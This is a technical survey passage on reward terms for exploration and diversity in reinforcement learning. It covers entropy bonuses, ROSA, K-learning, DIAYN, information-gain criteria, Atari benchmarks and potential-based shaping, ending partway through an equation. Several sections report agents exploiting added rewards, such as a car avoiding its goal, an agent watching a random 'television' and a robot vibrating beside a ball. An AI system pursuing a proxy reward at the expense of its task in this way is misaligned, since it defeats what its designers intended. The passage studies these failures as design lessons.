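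### The case against bonuses

GX-Chen and colleagues object that an entropy bonus leaves some probability on every action, however bad. They also show that adding a diversity score to the reward, or multiplying the reward by one, can rank a worse policy above a better one. Suppose answer A is correct and earns 1, answer B is wrong and earns 0, and the program multiplies each reward by the share of other answers that differ from it. A policy that gives A and B equally often scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A policy that gives A 95% of the time and B otherwise scores 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, although it is right almost twice as often.

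The best policy under this score still splits its answers evenly between A and B. But the score misranks some policies that are not yet optimal, which could lead training in the wrong direction. Adding the diversity score instead of multiplying by it can avoid some of these errors, but the result then depends on the weight, which may produce no variety if it is too small and favours wrong answers if it is too large.

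ROSA has no such weight, but the designer has to supply the distribution over reward functions. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more information than specifying an ordinary reward. The designer still faces the difficult choice of how much variety to encourage, and what kind, but makes it by choosing which reward functions to include and how likely each one should be.

### Results with language models

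GX-Chen and colleagues first trained a small network to output integers under two reward functions that were exact opposites. With ordinary training, the network learned nothing because the rewards cancelled out, but with ROSA it learned to produce both kinds of answer, each about half the time.

They then trained Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Each of four reward functions required a correct answer within a different length range. The shortest range was under 400 characters, and the longest was 4,000 to 40,000. Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and matched ordinary training on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

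The reward functions favored different answer lengths, and the resulting answers varied in length but not necessarily in substance. In one published example, the model solved a simple problem in 196 characters. Its long answer took 4,245, largely because it repeated the same steps and added general remarks about complex numbers.

In the last experiment, each problem had eight judges, only some of which had the right answer, and the model was not told which. With six, three or one of them correct, ROSA was more robust than ordinary training and than methods that penalise disagreement among judges. A model trained this way also had a higher pass@k on the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Pass@k suits ROSA because a policy that covers several judges' answers needs only one of them to be right.

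### Which uncertainty will training resolve?

GX-Chen and colleagues call the uncertainty about reward functions epistemic, but their own cases differ in whether more experience would remove it.

The noisy judges fit the description. If someone checked the judges and found a reliable one, the distribution would shrink to a single reward function. With one correct answer per problem, the best policy would then be deterministic. Variety would disappear as knowledge improved, just as an exploration bonus does. But the objective doesn't reward the agent for finding out which judge is right, so the agent varies its answers to hedge against the uncertainty without trying to reduce it.

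Uncertainty about what a user wants lasts longer. After millions of conversations, a model might have learned that exactly 60% of users prefer a short answer and still be unable to predict what the next one wants. For the training process, this uncertainty is aleatoric. Asking the user would resolve it for one conversation, but it would return in the next one.

In the experiment with different lengths, the designers knew everything about the reward. They knew that answers of any length could be correct, and they used a distribution of four reward functions because they wanted all four kinds of answer. They used the distribution to express a preference for variety, which is the purpose of a diversity reward.

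Treating diversity as a response to uncertainty therefore shifts the line between the two purposes but doesn't remove it. The fully informed agent at the lever machine knew the task reward. Under ROSA, the designer also has to ask whether further training could settle what the reward is. If it could, variety is a temporary hedge, and gathering information may be more useful. If the reward will differ between users, or the designer simply wants several solutions, the reason for variety will remain after training ends.

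## Whether rewarding diversity makes an agent learn more

Designers often use entropy bonuses and rewards for distinct skills to help an agent explore, assuming that an agent that does more things will learn more. This assumption can fail when the agent already understands most of the different things it could do, or when reaching anything new takes a long run of consistent actions.

### One unknown lever

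O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, describe a machine with N levers, only one of which is unknown. The first lever always pays 1 coin, and the other known levers always pay slightly less. The unknown lever pays either 2 coins every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, so pulling it once is enough to find out which.

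An agent's score is its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always pulling the best lever. An ideal planner pulls the unknown lever straight away. If that lever is good, the planner loses nothing. If it is bad, the planner loses 3 coins on that pull and uses the first lever from then on. Its average regret is 1.5.

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, does almost as well. The agent picks a possible world at random according to its current beliefs, then does what would be best in that world. Here it pulls the unknown lever half the time until it knows whether the lever is good. If the lever is good, the agent wastes one turn on average, costing it 1 coin. If the lever is bad, it loses 3 coins. Its average regret across the two cases is 2 coins.

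Soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus, does much worse. It pulls each lever with probability proportional to exp(expected reward/α), where α is the weight of the bonus. The unknown lever has an expected reward of zero, because 2 and −2 cancel out, so the only informative lever gets the lowest probability. With ten levers and α = 0.1, the agent would take about 196,000 pulls on average to try it. A larger α makes the agent more random, but even an agent that chose uniformly would need as many pulls on average as there are levers. The regret therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of levers.

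O'Donoghue and colleagues show that a small change fixes this. Their method, K-learning, averages exp(reward/α) over the agent's beliefs instead of applying the exponential to the average reward. With α = 0.1, the unknown lever scores (e²⁰ + e⁻²⁰)/2, or about 243 million, while the first lever scores e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the agent will almost certainly try the unknown lever first. K-learning's regret stays at or below 2.2 as the number of levers grows, and once the agent knows the unknown lever's reward, it always pulls the best lever.

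Like soft Q-learning, Thompson sampling and K-learning choose at random, but their randomness depends on what the agent doesn't know. Under soft Q-learning, each additional lever that the agent fully understands makes it less likely to try the lever it doesn't fully understand.

### Random steps rarely go far

The problem is worse when an agent has to take many steps to learn something. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this on DeepSea, a grid of N rows and N columns. The agent starts in the top-left corner, and at each step it drops one row and moves left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty. The only positive reward is in the bottom-right corner, which the agent reaches only by moving right at every step.

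An agent that chooses each move by coin toss succeeds about once in 2ᴺ episodes, which is about once in a thousand for N = 10 and once in a million for N = 20. An entropy bonus can't improve on this, because it rewards choosing at random, and the penalty makes the agent slightly less likely to move right. In the experiments, soft Q-learning's learning time grew roughly in proportion to 2ᴺ, while Thompson sampling and K-learning could handle much larger grids. The pattern was the same when the agents used neural networks.

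Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, use a chain of L states to explain what goes wrong. At each state, the agent can leave or accept a tiny penalty to continue. The last state is worth +1 or −1, with equal probability. Soft Q-learning needs on the order of 2ᴸ episodes to reach it, while Thompson sampling needs two on average and an ideal planner needs one.

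An agent can match its randomness to its beliefs and still learn slowly. At every state, there is a 50% chance that continuing is the best action, but an agent that continues with probability ½ at every state also needs on the order of 2ᴸ episodes, because it keeps giving up partway. That is never the best plan, whatever the last state is worth. Thompson sampling avoids this by sampling one possible world and acting on it for the whole episode, so the agent either goes all the way or leaves at once. It learns much sooner than soft Q-learning, even though its behaviour is less varied.

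### Could one agent's record replace another's?

These tests measure exploration by how quickly an agent finds a reward. Viteri and colleagues instead compare what two policies could reveal about an unknown world, whether or not that information helps with a task.

Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone with A's record of actions and observations can produce a record like B's without knowing which world A's record came from. They can use random numbers and let A collect as much experience as they like. For any desired accuracy, there must be one method that produces B's possible records with the right probabilities, to within that accuracy, in every world that might be the real one. A explores strictly better if it is also impossible to produce A's records from B's in this way.

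Viteri and colleagues measure failure by the error of the best available method in the world where it does worst. A method's error is the largest gap between the true probability of any event and the probability the method gives it. For an unknown yes-or-no answer, an error of zero means that the record determines the answer, and an error of ½ means that the best method does no better than a coin toss.

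In the alarm example, the agent chooses once between an inspection, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and a random display. Either way, the agent hears the alarm if it rings. An agent that inspects never sees the display in use, but it knows the display's probabilities, so it can use random numbers to produce a realistic display record.

An agent that plays cannot produce the result of the inspection. However long the alarm has been silent, the record so far is the same whether it will ring later or never. Any guess based on that record therefore has the same probabilities in both cases, so its error is at least ½. If an agent inspects with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2.

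### Variety is not evidence

Rewards for low counts and for surprise both favour the display. Viteri and colleagues prove that empowerment, which rewards an agent for influencing what it will observe, also favours it. While the display is on, the agent's choice of button determines the next digit, and only the digit's colour is random, so the agent receives a reward of 1 bit at every display step. Inspection leaves the display off, so the agent receives no empowerment reward afterwards. The agent already knew what the buttons do, so it learns nothing by keeping control of them.

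Viteri and colleagues built three even smaller worlds to examine rewards based on the variety of states or actions. In each world, one action reveals an unknown bit and the others reveal nothing about it.

One of these rewards, state-visitation entropy, is highest when the agent spreads its visits evenly over states. Suppose the agent can either take a test that leads to the left room in one possible world and the right room in the other, or pick a room at random, and that it then stays in that room. Within any given world the test always leads to the same room, so picking at random spreads visits more evenly, and the best policy under this reward never takes the test.

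The maximum occupancy principle rewards randomness in both actions and their outcomes. Here the agent can read the bit or move to one of two states at random. The best policy makes these three results equally likely, so the agent reads the bit a third of the time.

DIAYN rewards skills that an observer can tell apart. Its example has two skills and three actions. One action reads the bit, and the other two lead to states with different labels. The observer can identify the skill with certainty only if the two skills take different first actions, so at most one of them can read the bit. The skills can get as much reward when neither reads the bit as when one does.

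| Reward | What the best policies do | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Low visit counts, over 64 steps or more | Never inspect | ½ |
| Surprise | Never inspect | ½ |
| Empowerment | Never inspect | ½ |
| State-visitation entropy | Never take the test | ½ |
| Maximum occupancy principle | Read the bit a third of the time | ⅓ |
| DIAYN | Read the bit at most half the time | ¼ to ½ |

These errors come from four different worlds, so they do not rank the rewards.

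An action is informative if its result depends on which world the agent is in, and it adds variety if its result changes between runs in the same world. A perfectly reliable test is as informative as possible, but it adds no variety because it always gives the same result in a given world. A reward for variety can therefore steer an agent away from it.

The proofs concern the best possible policies, judged on a single run, but an agent may learn more during training than its final policy would show. In the DIAYN example, an agent that began by choosing at random and restarted many times would soon read the bit by chance. In DeepSea, however, the informative sequence is long, so an agent is unlikely to find it this way.

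### Rewards for changing beliefs

Rewarding an agent for changing its beliefs seems safer, but the measure of change matters. Viteri and colleagues give an example with four unknown bits, which make 16 equally likely worlds. The agent can choose FULL, which reveals all four bits at once, or PARTIAL, which reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. They compare four ways to measure each change in the agent's beliefs:

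| Measure of belief change | Total for FULL | Total for PARTIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |

The measures in the last two rows favour PARTIAL, even though it reveals less than FULL. When the measure is the sum of absolute changes in probability, each bit revealed under PARTIAL adds 1, because it rules out half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the others. With eight worlds left, for example, four probabilities fall from ⅛ to 0 and four rise from ⅛ to ¼. PARTIAL reveals three bits, so its total is 3. Under FULL, one probability rises from 1/16 to 1 and fifteen fall from 1/16 to 0, for a total of only 1.88.

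The sum of absolute changes depends on the route taken, like the distance a hiker walks. On average, total information gain and total squared change depend only on the start and end points, like the hiker's change in height. The two measures that fail here do favour inspection in the alarm example, so a reward can pass one test of this kind and fail another.

### When information gain works

Viteri and colleagues prove that a strict improvement in exploration always increases total undiscounted information gain if the agent considers a finite number of worlds, gives each a nonzero probability, and has finite sets of actions and observations. The same holds for squared changes in probability. If some policy can reproduce the records of every other policy, only policies that can do this get the largest total.

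The finite number of worlds matters because the criterion is based on the worst case, while information gain is an average. If the least likely world has a probability of 1%, an error of ½ in that world makes the average error at least 0.005, so an average below 0.005 rules out such an error.

The alarm example has infinitely many worlds, one for each possible delay and one in which the alarm never rings. The agent starts with a probability of ½ that it never rings, ¼ that it rings at the first opportunity, ⅛ at the second, and so on, which gives an initial uncertainty of 2 bits. An agent that never inspects still gains all 2 bits on average if it listens forever, because the probability of a future alarm shrinks with every silence, falling to about 0.1% after ten silent opportunities. Without discounting, every policy therefore has the same total information gain. With any discount factor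 below 1, or over any fixed number of steps, information gain favours inspection because inspecting resolves the uncertainty sooner.

This tie also shows how demanding the criterion is. An agent that has become 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring still has an error of ½, because it would be wrong in the unlikely worlds where the alarm rings late. For most purposes, skipping the inspection slows that agent's learning but doesn't prevent it. State-visitation entropy fails more seriously in its example, because an agent that skips the test never learns anything about the bit.

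Sometimes no policy can reveal everything. For example, if an agent can read only one of two unknown bits before it loses the ability to act usefully, it will never learn the other. Viteri and colleagues construct a score that rewards every strict improvement, even with infinitely many worlds, but in a case like this, maximizing the score can only produce a compromise. They also prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score accurately for every policy.

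The researchers tried a simplified version on 22 small sets of four or eight worlds. They compared policies that minimised the average error over three-step experiments with policies that maximised squared belief change. On four-step experiments, the error-minimising policies had a lower worst error in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. This is modest support for the criterion, because the researchers designed the analysis after looking at the cases, and in an earlier benchmark the criterion never beat the same alternative. The program calculated all the policies from the known probabilities of each world, so none of them learned from experience.

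### Four kinds of reward on small grids

Kayal and colleagues directly compare agents that do learn. They used MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds in which the agent sees only a small area in front of it. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, with no reward until the end. In FourRooms, it must find a goal placed at random in one of four connected rooms.

They gave otherwise similar agents one of four added terms: a visit-count bonus, a prediction-error bonus with learned features, an entropy bonus, or DIAYN's reward. The DIAYN agents spent 25 million frames learning ten skills without any task reward, then 15 million learning the task. The table gives the average number of frames before an agent reached the goal for the first and third time, over five runs. DIAYN's figures for task training exclude the frames spent learning skills.

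| Added term | DoorKey, first time | DoorKey, third time | FourRooms, first time | FourRooms, third time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 496,000 | 783,000 | 15,500 | 51,800 |
| Prediction error | 1,089,000 | 1,684,000 | 89,400 | 274,900 |
| Entropy bonus | 595,000 | 3,301,000 | 2,479,000 | 6,875,000 |
| DIAYN, learning skills | Never | Never | 2,100 | 14,500 |
| DIAYN, learning the task | 2,087,000 | 2,517,000 | 29,200 | 69,700 |
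| None | 1,242,000 | 3,187,000 | 25,200 | 150,200 |

On DoorKey, agents rewarded with visit counts and agents rewarded with the entropy bonus first reached the goal at about the same time, given how much the runs varied. But the entropy-bonus agents took about four times as long as the visit-count agents to reach it a third time. Kayal and colleagues infer that finding a reward and learning to return to it are separate problems, and that the entropy bonus may not help with learning to return. Agents with visit counts also earned the most task reward across all the environments, and their behaviour became less random as their bonus shrank.

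The poor first-time result for entropy on FourRooms is less reliable than it looks. The reported standard deviation is 5.5 million frames, more than twice the average, which implies that the result comes almost entirely from one run of about 12 million frames. Kayal and colleagues also gave every agent a small entropy bonus to keep training stable, including the agents listed as having no added term.

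While learning the task, DIAYN agents covered more grid positions and saw more distinct observations than the other agents in most environments, but they earned less task reward than agents trained on the task reward alone. In DoorKey, the agent must reach the key, the door and the goal in that order, and none of the skill-learning runs did so. Kayal and colleagues tested only one method of each kind, so another way of learning skills might do better.

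### How a diversity reward can discourage exploration

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, suggest that rewarding distinct skills can work against exploration. DIAYN's discriminator is trained on states the agent has already visited, so it is likely to misidentify the skill in new states, which lowers the agent's reward for reaching them.

If the discriminator goes from certainty to guessing among five skills, the agent loses 1.61 in reward per step. If the task gives no reward until the agent succeeds, nothing offsets that loss before then. A count-based bonus has the opposite effect, because it is largest where the agent has never been.

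The reward would recover if one skill kept visiting the new area, because the discriminator would learn to associate the area with that skill. But until that happens, the agent has little incentive to keep going back. Yang and colleagues argue this from the form of the reward and do not isolate the effect in an experiment. Their argument is consistent with the results of Kayal and colleagues, whose DIAYN agents often stayed in corners or other places that were easy to tell apart.

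Yang and colleagues also warn that an agent can earn a diversity reward by failing in several distinct ways, such as reaching for different wrong places. They therefore look for variety only among successful attempts. They sort human demonstrations of a robot task into three patterns, train a policy to imitate each pattern, and then improve each policy using only the task reward. In a task of putting a book in a caddy, the robot learned to turn the book either clockwise or anticlockwise. Because there is no diversity reward while the policy explores, it isn't penalized for entering new states.

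### Where variety did help

DIAYN's best result in the MiniGrid experiments was on FourRooms, where agents still learning skills found the goal sooner than any others. Kayal and colleagues suggest that skills help there because the rooms are similar, so a skill that works in one may work in another. This can't fully explain the first success, which came after about 2,100 frames on average, because the agents collected 2,048 frames before each update and had barely begun to learn any skills. The third success, after 14,500 frames, is better evidence for their explanation, though it came after only about seven updates.

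Random actions can also help when the agent has no good way to recognise new states. Kayal and colleagues repeated their tests with images instead of a simple code for each grid square. Visit counts worked much less well, because the program had to group similar images together and often missed the details that mattered. The entropy bonus doesn't depend on recognising states. On a smaller version of DoorKey, agents with the entropy bonus first reached the goal after 26,900 frames on average, compared with 93,500 for agents with visit counts and 31,400 for agents with no added term. Most of the entropy bonus's advantage over visit counts therefore came from avoiding the delay that poor counting caused.

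O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms with an entropy bonus are easy to combine with neural networks and perform very well when efficient exploration is not the main difficulty. If rewards are frequent, slightly random behaviour may be enough to find improvements. Tarbouriech and colleagues keep the entropy bonus but weight it separately for each action in each state, based on how uncertain the agent is about the reward there. Their method, VAPOR, needs only one episode to reach the end of the chain.

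Varied behaviour can also be informative for a different learner. Yang and colleagues used their robot policies to generate training data for two larger models that control robots from images and written instructions. They compared this data with an equal amount from policies trained in the usual way, which tended to solve each task in a single way. After brief further training on new tasks, one model succeeded 16.5% of the time with the varied data and 13.5% with the standard data, and the other succeeded 16.7% and 9.4% of the time, respectively. Unlike the robot policies, the larger models had not already learned the tasks, so seeing a second way to turn the book could still teach them something.

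## Agents that keep seeking novelty after learning is done

A term added to the reward can change what an agent does during training, after it, or both. The designer of an exploration bonus wants to change only what the agent does during training. The bonus may also change the final behaviour, depending on how much reward it still provides at the end of training and how much task reward the agent must give up to collect it.

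### When the added term outweighs the task

Suppose the task reward favours option A over option B by Δ per step, while the added term settles at a level that favours B over A by b per step. The augmented reward then favours A by

Δ − βb

so the agent ends on B whenever βb is greater than Δ. Further training won't correct this, because B is the better option under the reward the agent trains on. When actions have delayed effects, Δ and b are differences in return.

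If an exploration bonus fades to zero, the agent eventually settles on A whatever the weight, but this can take a long time. A bonus of β/√n drops below Δ only after (β/Δ)² visits, which is 10,000 if β = 1 and Δ = 0.01. In a world with a million state-action pairs, visiting each one 10,000 times would take 10 billion steps.

In *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tracked the bonus from random network distillation while simulated robots trained on two tasks, one with a robotic hand and one in a large maze. The bonus did not reach zero in either task, and in the maze it rose. A bonus that should eventually fade can therefore last through a whole training run of realistic length.

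The prediction-error bonus for flipping a fair coin stays at 1 bit per flip. If that bonus is weighted by β = 0.2, an agent will keep flipping the coin unless something else yields at least 0.2 more task reward per step.

Lidayan and colleagues built a small version of this problem, a row of eight states with a task reward only in the last. One step from the start, the agent can watch a "television", an action that moves it at random between two neighbouring states. Its prediction of where it will land is wrong half the time, which gives an average bonus of η/4 per step, where η is the bonus's weight. At η = 4, watching gives a total bonus of about 7 over an eight-step episode. With η at 4 or more, the agent reliably learned to watch the television and collected almost no task reward.

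An entropy bonus makes an agent at a lever machine mix its choices, but in longer tasks it can also make the agent prefer the wrong option. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes an agent that first chooses between a good state and a bad one, then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, the reward is 1 for numbers from −0.1 to 0.1 and −20 for all others. In the bad state, the reward is always −1. The best possible reward is therefore higher in the good state by Δ = 2.

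If an agent chooses uniformly from an interval, the entropy of its choice is the natural logarithm of the interval's length. In the bad state the agent can use the whole range, which gives an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. In the good state it must stay within an interval of length 0.2, which gives an entropy of ln 0.2, or −1.61. Entropy is therefore 2.30 higher in the bad state, and this difference, multiplied by α, outweighs the task reward for any α above about 0.87 (ignoring the discount factor, which is close to 1). Zhang and colleagues used α = 1. Soft actor-critic centred its choices on actions that lead to the bad state, while PPO, a standard algorithm that does not maximise entropy, chose the good state.

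Zhang and colleagues stress that this is the algorithm's final behavior, and that better exploration would not prevent it. They also trained a simulated quadrotor to follow a path. Soft actor-critic learned quickly under simplified physics but always failed under a more realistic model, where PPO succeeded. They attribute the failure to moments in flight when only a narrow range of actions avoids disaster.

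In some tasks, an exploration bonus does no harm at any weight, because it never favours a worse policy. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* gives the example of an agent that must reproduce a dictated sequence, where each correct symbol earns reward and lets the agent continue. A policy that gets further sees everything a worse policy would have seen and more, so it collects at least as much bonus. The paper proves that adding any nonnegative bonus for what the agent has observed leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

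### One paying lever in a hundred

Lidayan and colleagues used a machine with 100 levers to compare a reward term that runs out with one that lasts. One lever earned 10 on every pull and the others earned nothing. All agents pulled levers at random for the first 20 steps, then gradually reduced their random pulls to one in 20.

The first added term used a running score, called a potential, which was the number of different levers the agent had tried. After each pull, the agent received

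0.9 × new score − old score

where 0.9 is the discount factor. If it had already tried k levers, pulling one of them again brought −0.1k, while pulling a new one brought 0.9 − 0.1k. A new lever was therefore worth 0.9 more than a familiar one, far less than the 10 from the paying lever, and this advantage disappears once the agent has tried everything. The agent tried more levers than one with no added term, then settled on the paying lever.

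The other term was ten times the entropy of the agent's last ten pulls. With this term, the agent kept leaving the rewarding lever and returning to it. It collected more augmented reward than it would have by staying, but less task reward.

Ten pulls of one lever have zero entropy, and pulls of ten different levers have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30. With a weight of 10, that entropy adds a bonus of 23 per pull. An agent that used the rewarded lever only once in ten pulls would lose an average of 9 in task reward per pull, so its total reward would still be higher by 14 per pull. Replacing just one pull in ten adds 0.325 to the entropy, for a bonus of 3.25 per pull, and lowers task reward by an average of 1 per pull. Staying at the rewarded lever would maximize average total reward per pull only if the weight were below about 3.

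### A car that avoided the goal

The same condition applies to added reward terms unrelated to novelty or variety. In Lidayan and colleagues' version of Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley and has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to reach a flag. It receives a reward of -1 on every step until it reaches the flag or 200 steps have passed. As a hint, they also rewarded the car for its current distance from the valley's lowest point.

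Early in training, the hint helped the car climb further up the slopes. Later, the car learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it ends the episode and stops the extra reward. The hint had a weight of 4, so at a distance d from the lowest point the car received 4d − 1 per step. A car that rocked between the slopes at an average distance of more than 0.25 therefore gained more reward the longer the episode lasted. The flag is about 1 unit from the lowest point, so with a weight below 1, the hint would not have offset the penalty of 1 per step at any position short of the flag.

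Lidayan and colleagues note that the result depends on the weight. They also tried a potential based on the greatest distance the car had reached so far, which cannot keep growing in a valley of limited width. With this added term, the car learned to reach the flag sooner than without one.

### Bonuses and random exploration on Atari games

In larger tasks, researchers usually report scores, which give less direct evidence of what an agent is pursuing. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compared four exploration bonuses with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. Two bonuses used pseudo-counts, one used random network distillation, and one used prediction errors with learned features. All the agents used the same learning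 algorithm, Rainbow, for 200 million frames on each of 60 Atari games.

On Montezuma's Revenge, three of the four bonuses led to average scores close to 5,000, while ε-greedy exploration did poorly. But on the six other games that researchers had classed as hardest to explore, no bonus had a clear advantage, and ε-greedy beat them all on Gravitar. Over all 60 games, the bonuses lowered scores about as much as they raised them. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), reached similar conclusions on fewer games.

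Average scores on six of the games after 50 million frames, a quarter of the way through training, show how uneven the effects were:

| Game | ε-greedy | Random network distillation | Pseudo-counts (2016 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 |
| James Bond | 601 | 633 | 670 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 |
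| Robotank | 62 | 62 | 5 |

One possible reason is that the researchers had tuned the weights on Montezuma's Revenge, where a strong incentive to explore is useful. However, retuning two of the bonuses on five other games did not change the overall result. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus, because it trains more often on rare but important experiences.

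The lower scores could mean that the bonuses sometimes outweighed the task reward, but a bonus could also lower a score by slowing the agent's learning. Some agents may even have had too little bonus. Taïga and colleagues found that scores on the hard games mostly levelled off or fell when they extended training to a billion frames. They suggest that the bonuses may have collapsed after the agents stopped making progress.

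*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) later found a similar inconsistency with PPO across 61 Atari games. Random network distillation helped greatly on Montezuma's Revenge but substantially hurt performance on James Bond. In the table above, the same bonus slightly raised the score on James Bond, so the harm depends on the learning algorithm and the bonus's weight as well as the game. The paper's method, EIPO, adjusts that weight during training.

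### Current reward or leftover habit?

When an agent still seeks novelty at the end of training, the added reward term may still be reinforcing that behavior, or the term may have faded and the agent has not yet unlearned it.

*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) describes how an agent can keep favouring an action after the bonus for it has stopped. The agent's estimate of the action's value includes the bonuses it has already received. Suppose the agent moves its estimate 10% of the way towards each new reward, and a steady bonus of 1 stops. The estimate will still include 0.35 of that bonus after ten more updates, but only 0.005 after 50.

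An overestimate like this tends to correct itself, because the agent keeps choosing the overvalued action and learns from each result that falls short of its estimate. The correction stops when training stops. The agent may also never recover if pursuing the bonus kept it from discovering something better. Chen, Hong and colleagues describe a maze in which unvisited places along a bottom corridor draw the agent away from task rewards at the top. If the agent has settled into a routine by the time the bonus fades, it may not go back to look for those rewards.

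Mark and colleagues ran experiments that help separate the explanations. In the simplest one, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. It starts with demonstrations of a long route over the wall, although a shorter one goes under it. They added a count-based bonus with a weight of 5, so any place the agent had visited fewer than about 25 times gave more reward than the goal. The agent explored widely enough to gather the information needed for the short route, but the best policy under the combined reward didn't head for the goal. A new policy, trained on the same experience using only the task reward, took the short route.

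They did the same with two simulated running tasks. Agents with a bonus scored 27.5 on average, while policies retrained without it scored 73. In some runs, the retrained policy succeeded even though the exploring agent had never learned to reach the goal. Removing the bonus may not explain the whole improvement, because the retraining also used successful steps more often than they occurred in the data.

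In another comparison, Mark and colleagues trained new networks on the same experience but kept the bonus, frozen at its current values. These policies did substantially worse than those trained without the bonus. The new networks had no habits left over from early training, so in these tasks the bonus was still rewarding the wrong behaviour.

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) uses separate policies for exploration and the task from the start. The exploration policy collects experience and trains only on the bonus, while the task policy learns from that experience. On DeepSea, the grid where the agent must move right at every step, the task policy solved the task even though the exploration policy never reached high returns. On a harder task, the differences between the two policies appeared to interfere with learning.

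All these experiments train a separate policy. Few experiments remove the term at the end of training and then continue with the same agent. Training DIAYN's skills further on a task reward comes close, but Eysenbach and colleagues measured how quickly the robots learned the task, not how long their old behaviour lasted.

A direct test would be to copy the trained agent, set the bonus weight β to zero for one copy, and keep training both. If only the copy without the bonus stopped seeking novelty, the bonus was still causing the behaviour. If both copies stopped, the behaviour was probably left over from earlier training, and more training could remove it. If neither stopped, the agent might not have experienced anything better.

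### Inferring an agent's goals

An agent that keeps watching a television doesn't necessarily value novelty. Lidayan and colleagues' eight-state agent stored a table with one number for each action in each state, and mostly chose the action with the highest number. Nothing in the table represented novelty. If the designers stopped training and then made the television predictable, the agent would keep watching, because its numbers would stay the same.

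A more complex agent might respond to novelty itself. One way to test this would be to stop training, move the source of novelty, and see whether the agent follows it.

An agent may also have one policy for exploring and another for the task. In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) trained Atari agents that switched between the two during a game. In one version, the exploring policy pursued only a bonus from random network distillation. They measured performance by running the task policy alone. Someone who watched only the training games would see long stretches of novelty seeking and learn little about how the agent behaves when it is trying to score.

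Conversely, an agent that sticks to the task may still have been trained with a lasting incentive to do something else. On the machine with 100 levers, an agent with an entropy weight of 2 would do best to stay at the paying lever, just like an agent with no added term, because staying is best for weights up to about 3. If the payout fell from 10 to 5 and training continued, that limit would fall to about 1.5, and the agent with the entropy term, unlike the other, would then have an incentive to start leaving the lever.

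### Using a fading bonus to get variety

The opposite mistake is to use an exploration bonus when the aim is lasting variety. Suppose a robot has two routes with returns of 1 and 0.99, and its designer wants it to keep using both. With a count-based bonus of 1/√n, the robot stops taking the worse route after about 10,000 trips along it, because the bonus no longer makes up for the 0.01 difference in return. With an entropy bonus and α = 0.1, it would take that route 47.5% of the time, however long it trained.

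When an agent has no task reward and its bonus reaches zero everywhere, all policies are equally good, so it has no incentive to keep any of the behaviours it tried while exploring. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) studies agents that train on a bonus alone before they receive a task. Bonuses based on prediction errors quickly shrank towards zero as the agents' models improved, while a count-based bonus shrank less. The paper argues that the shrinking bonuses prevented further learning and help to explain why these agents did poorly later.

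Its own method, C-BET, rewards rare changes in the environment and periodically resets its counts so that the reward does not run out. Resets alone were not enough, since agents with ordinary visit counts still did badly in new environments when their counts were reset. The study measures the size of each bonus, not how many distinct behaviours an agent retained, so it is only indirect evidence that fading bonuses reduce variety.

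Never Give Up resets its bonus at the start of every run, and a bonus that is reset this way can also keep outweighing the task reward. The designer then has to accept or limit the resulting loss of task reward, as with any diversity reward.

A fading bonus still leaves behind a varied record of experience, even if the final agent has only one routine. Mark and colleagues' retrained policies relied on such records. An exploration bonus may be enough for a designer who needs varied training data and doesn't mind how the agent that collected it finally behaves.

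## Ways to end exploration and to limit the cost of diversity

An exploration bonus can take longer to fade than the training run lasts. Designers have other ways to keep it from affecting the agent's final behaviour. The oldest is to give the bonus a form that cancels out over time.

### Rewards that cancel out

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two early failures of added rewards. A soccer-playing robot that received a reward for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. An agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles, because it gained reward whenever it approached the goal and lost nothing when it moved away.

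Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward. In their alternative, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a reward, and moving back brings a penalty of about the same size. If three states have potentials of 2, 5 and 3 and there is no discounting, an agent that visits them in that order and returns to the first receives rewards of 3, −2 and −1, which sum to zero.

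With discounting, the added rewards over three steps are

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

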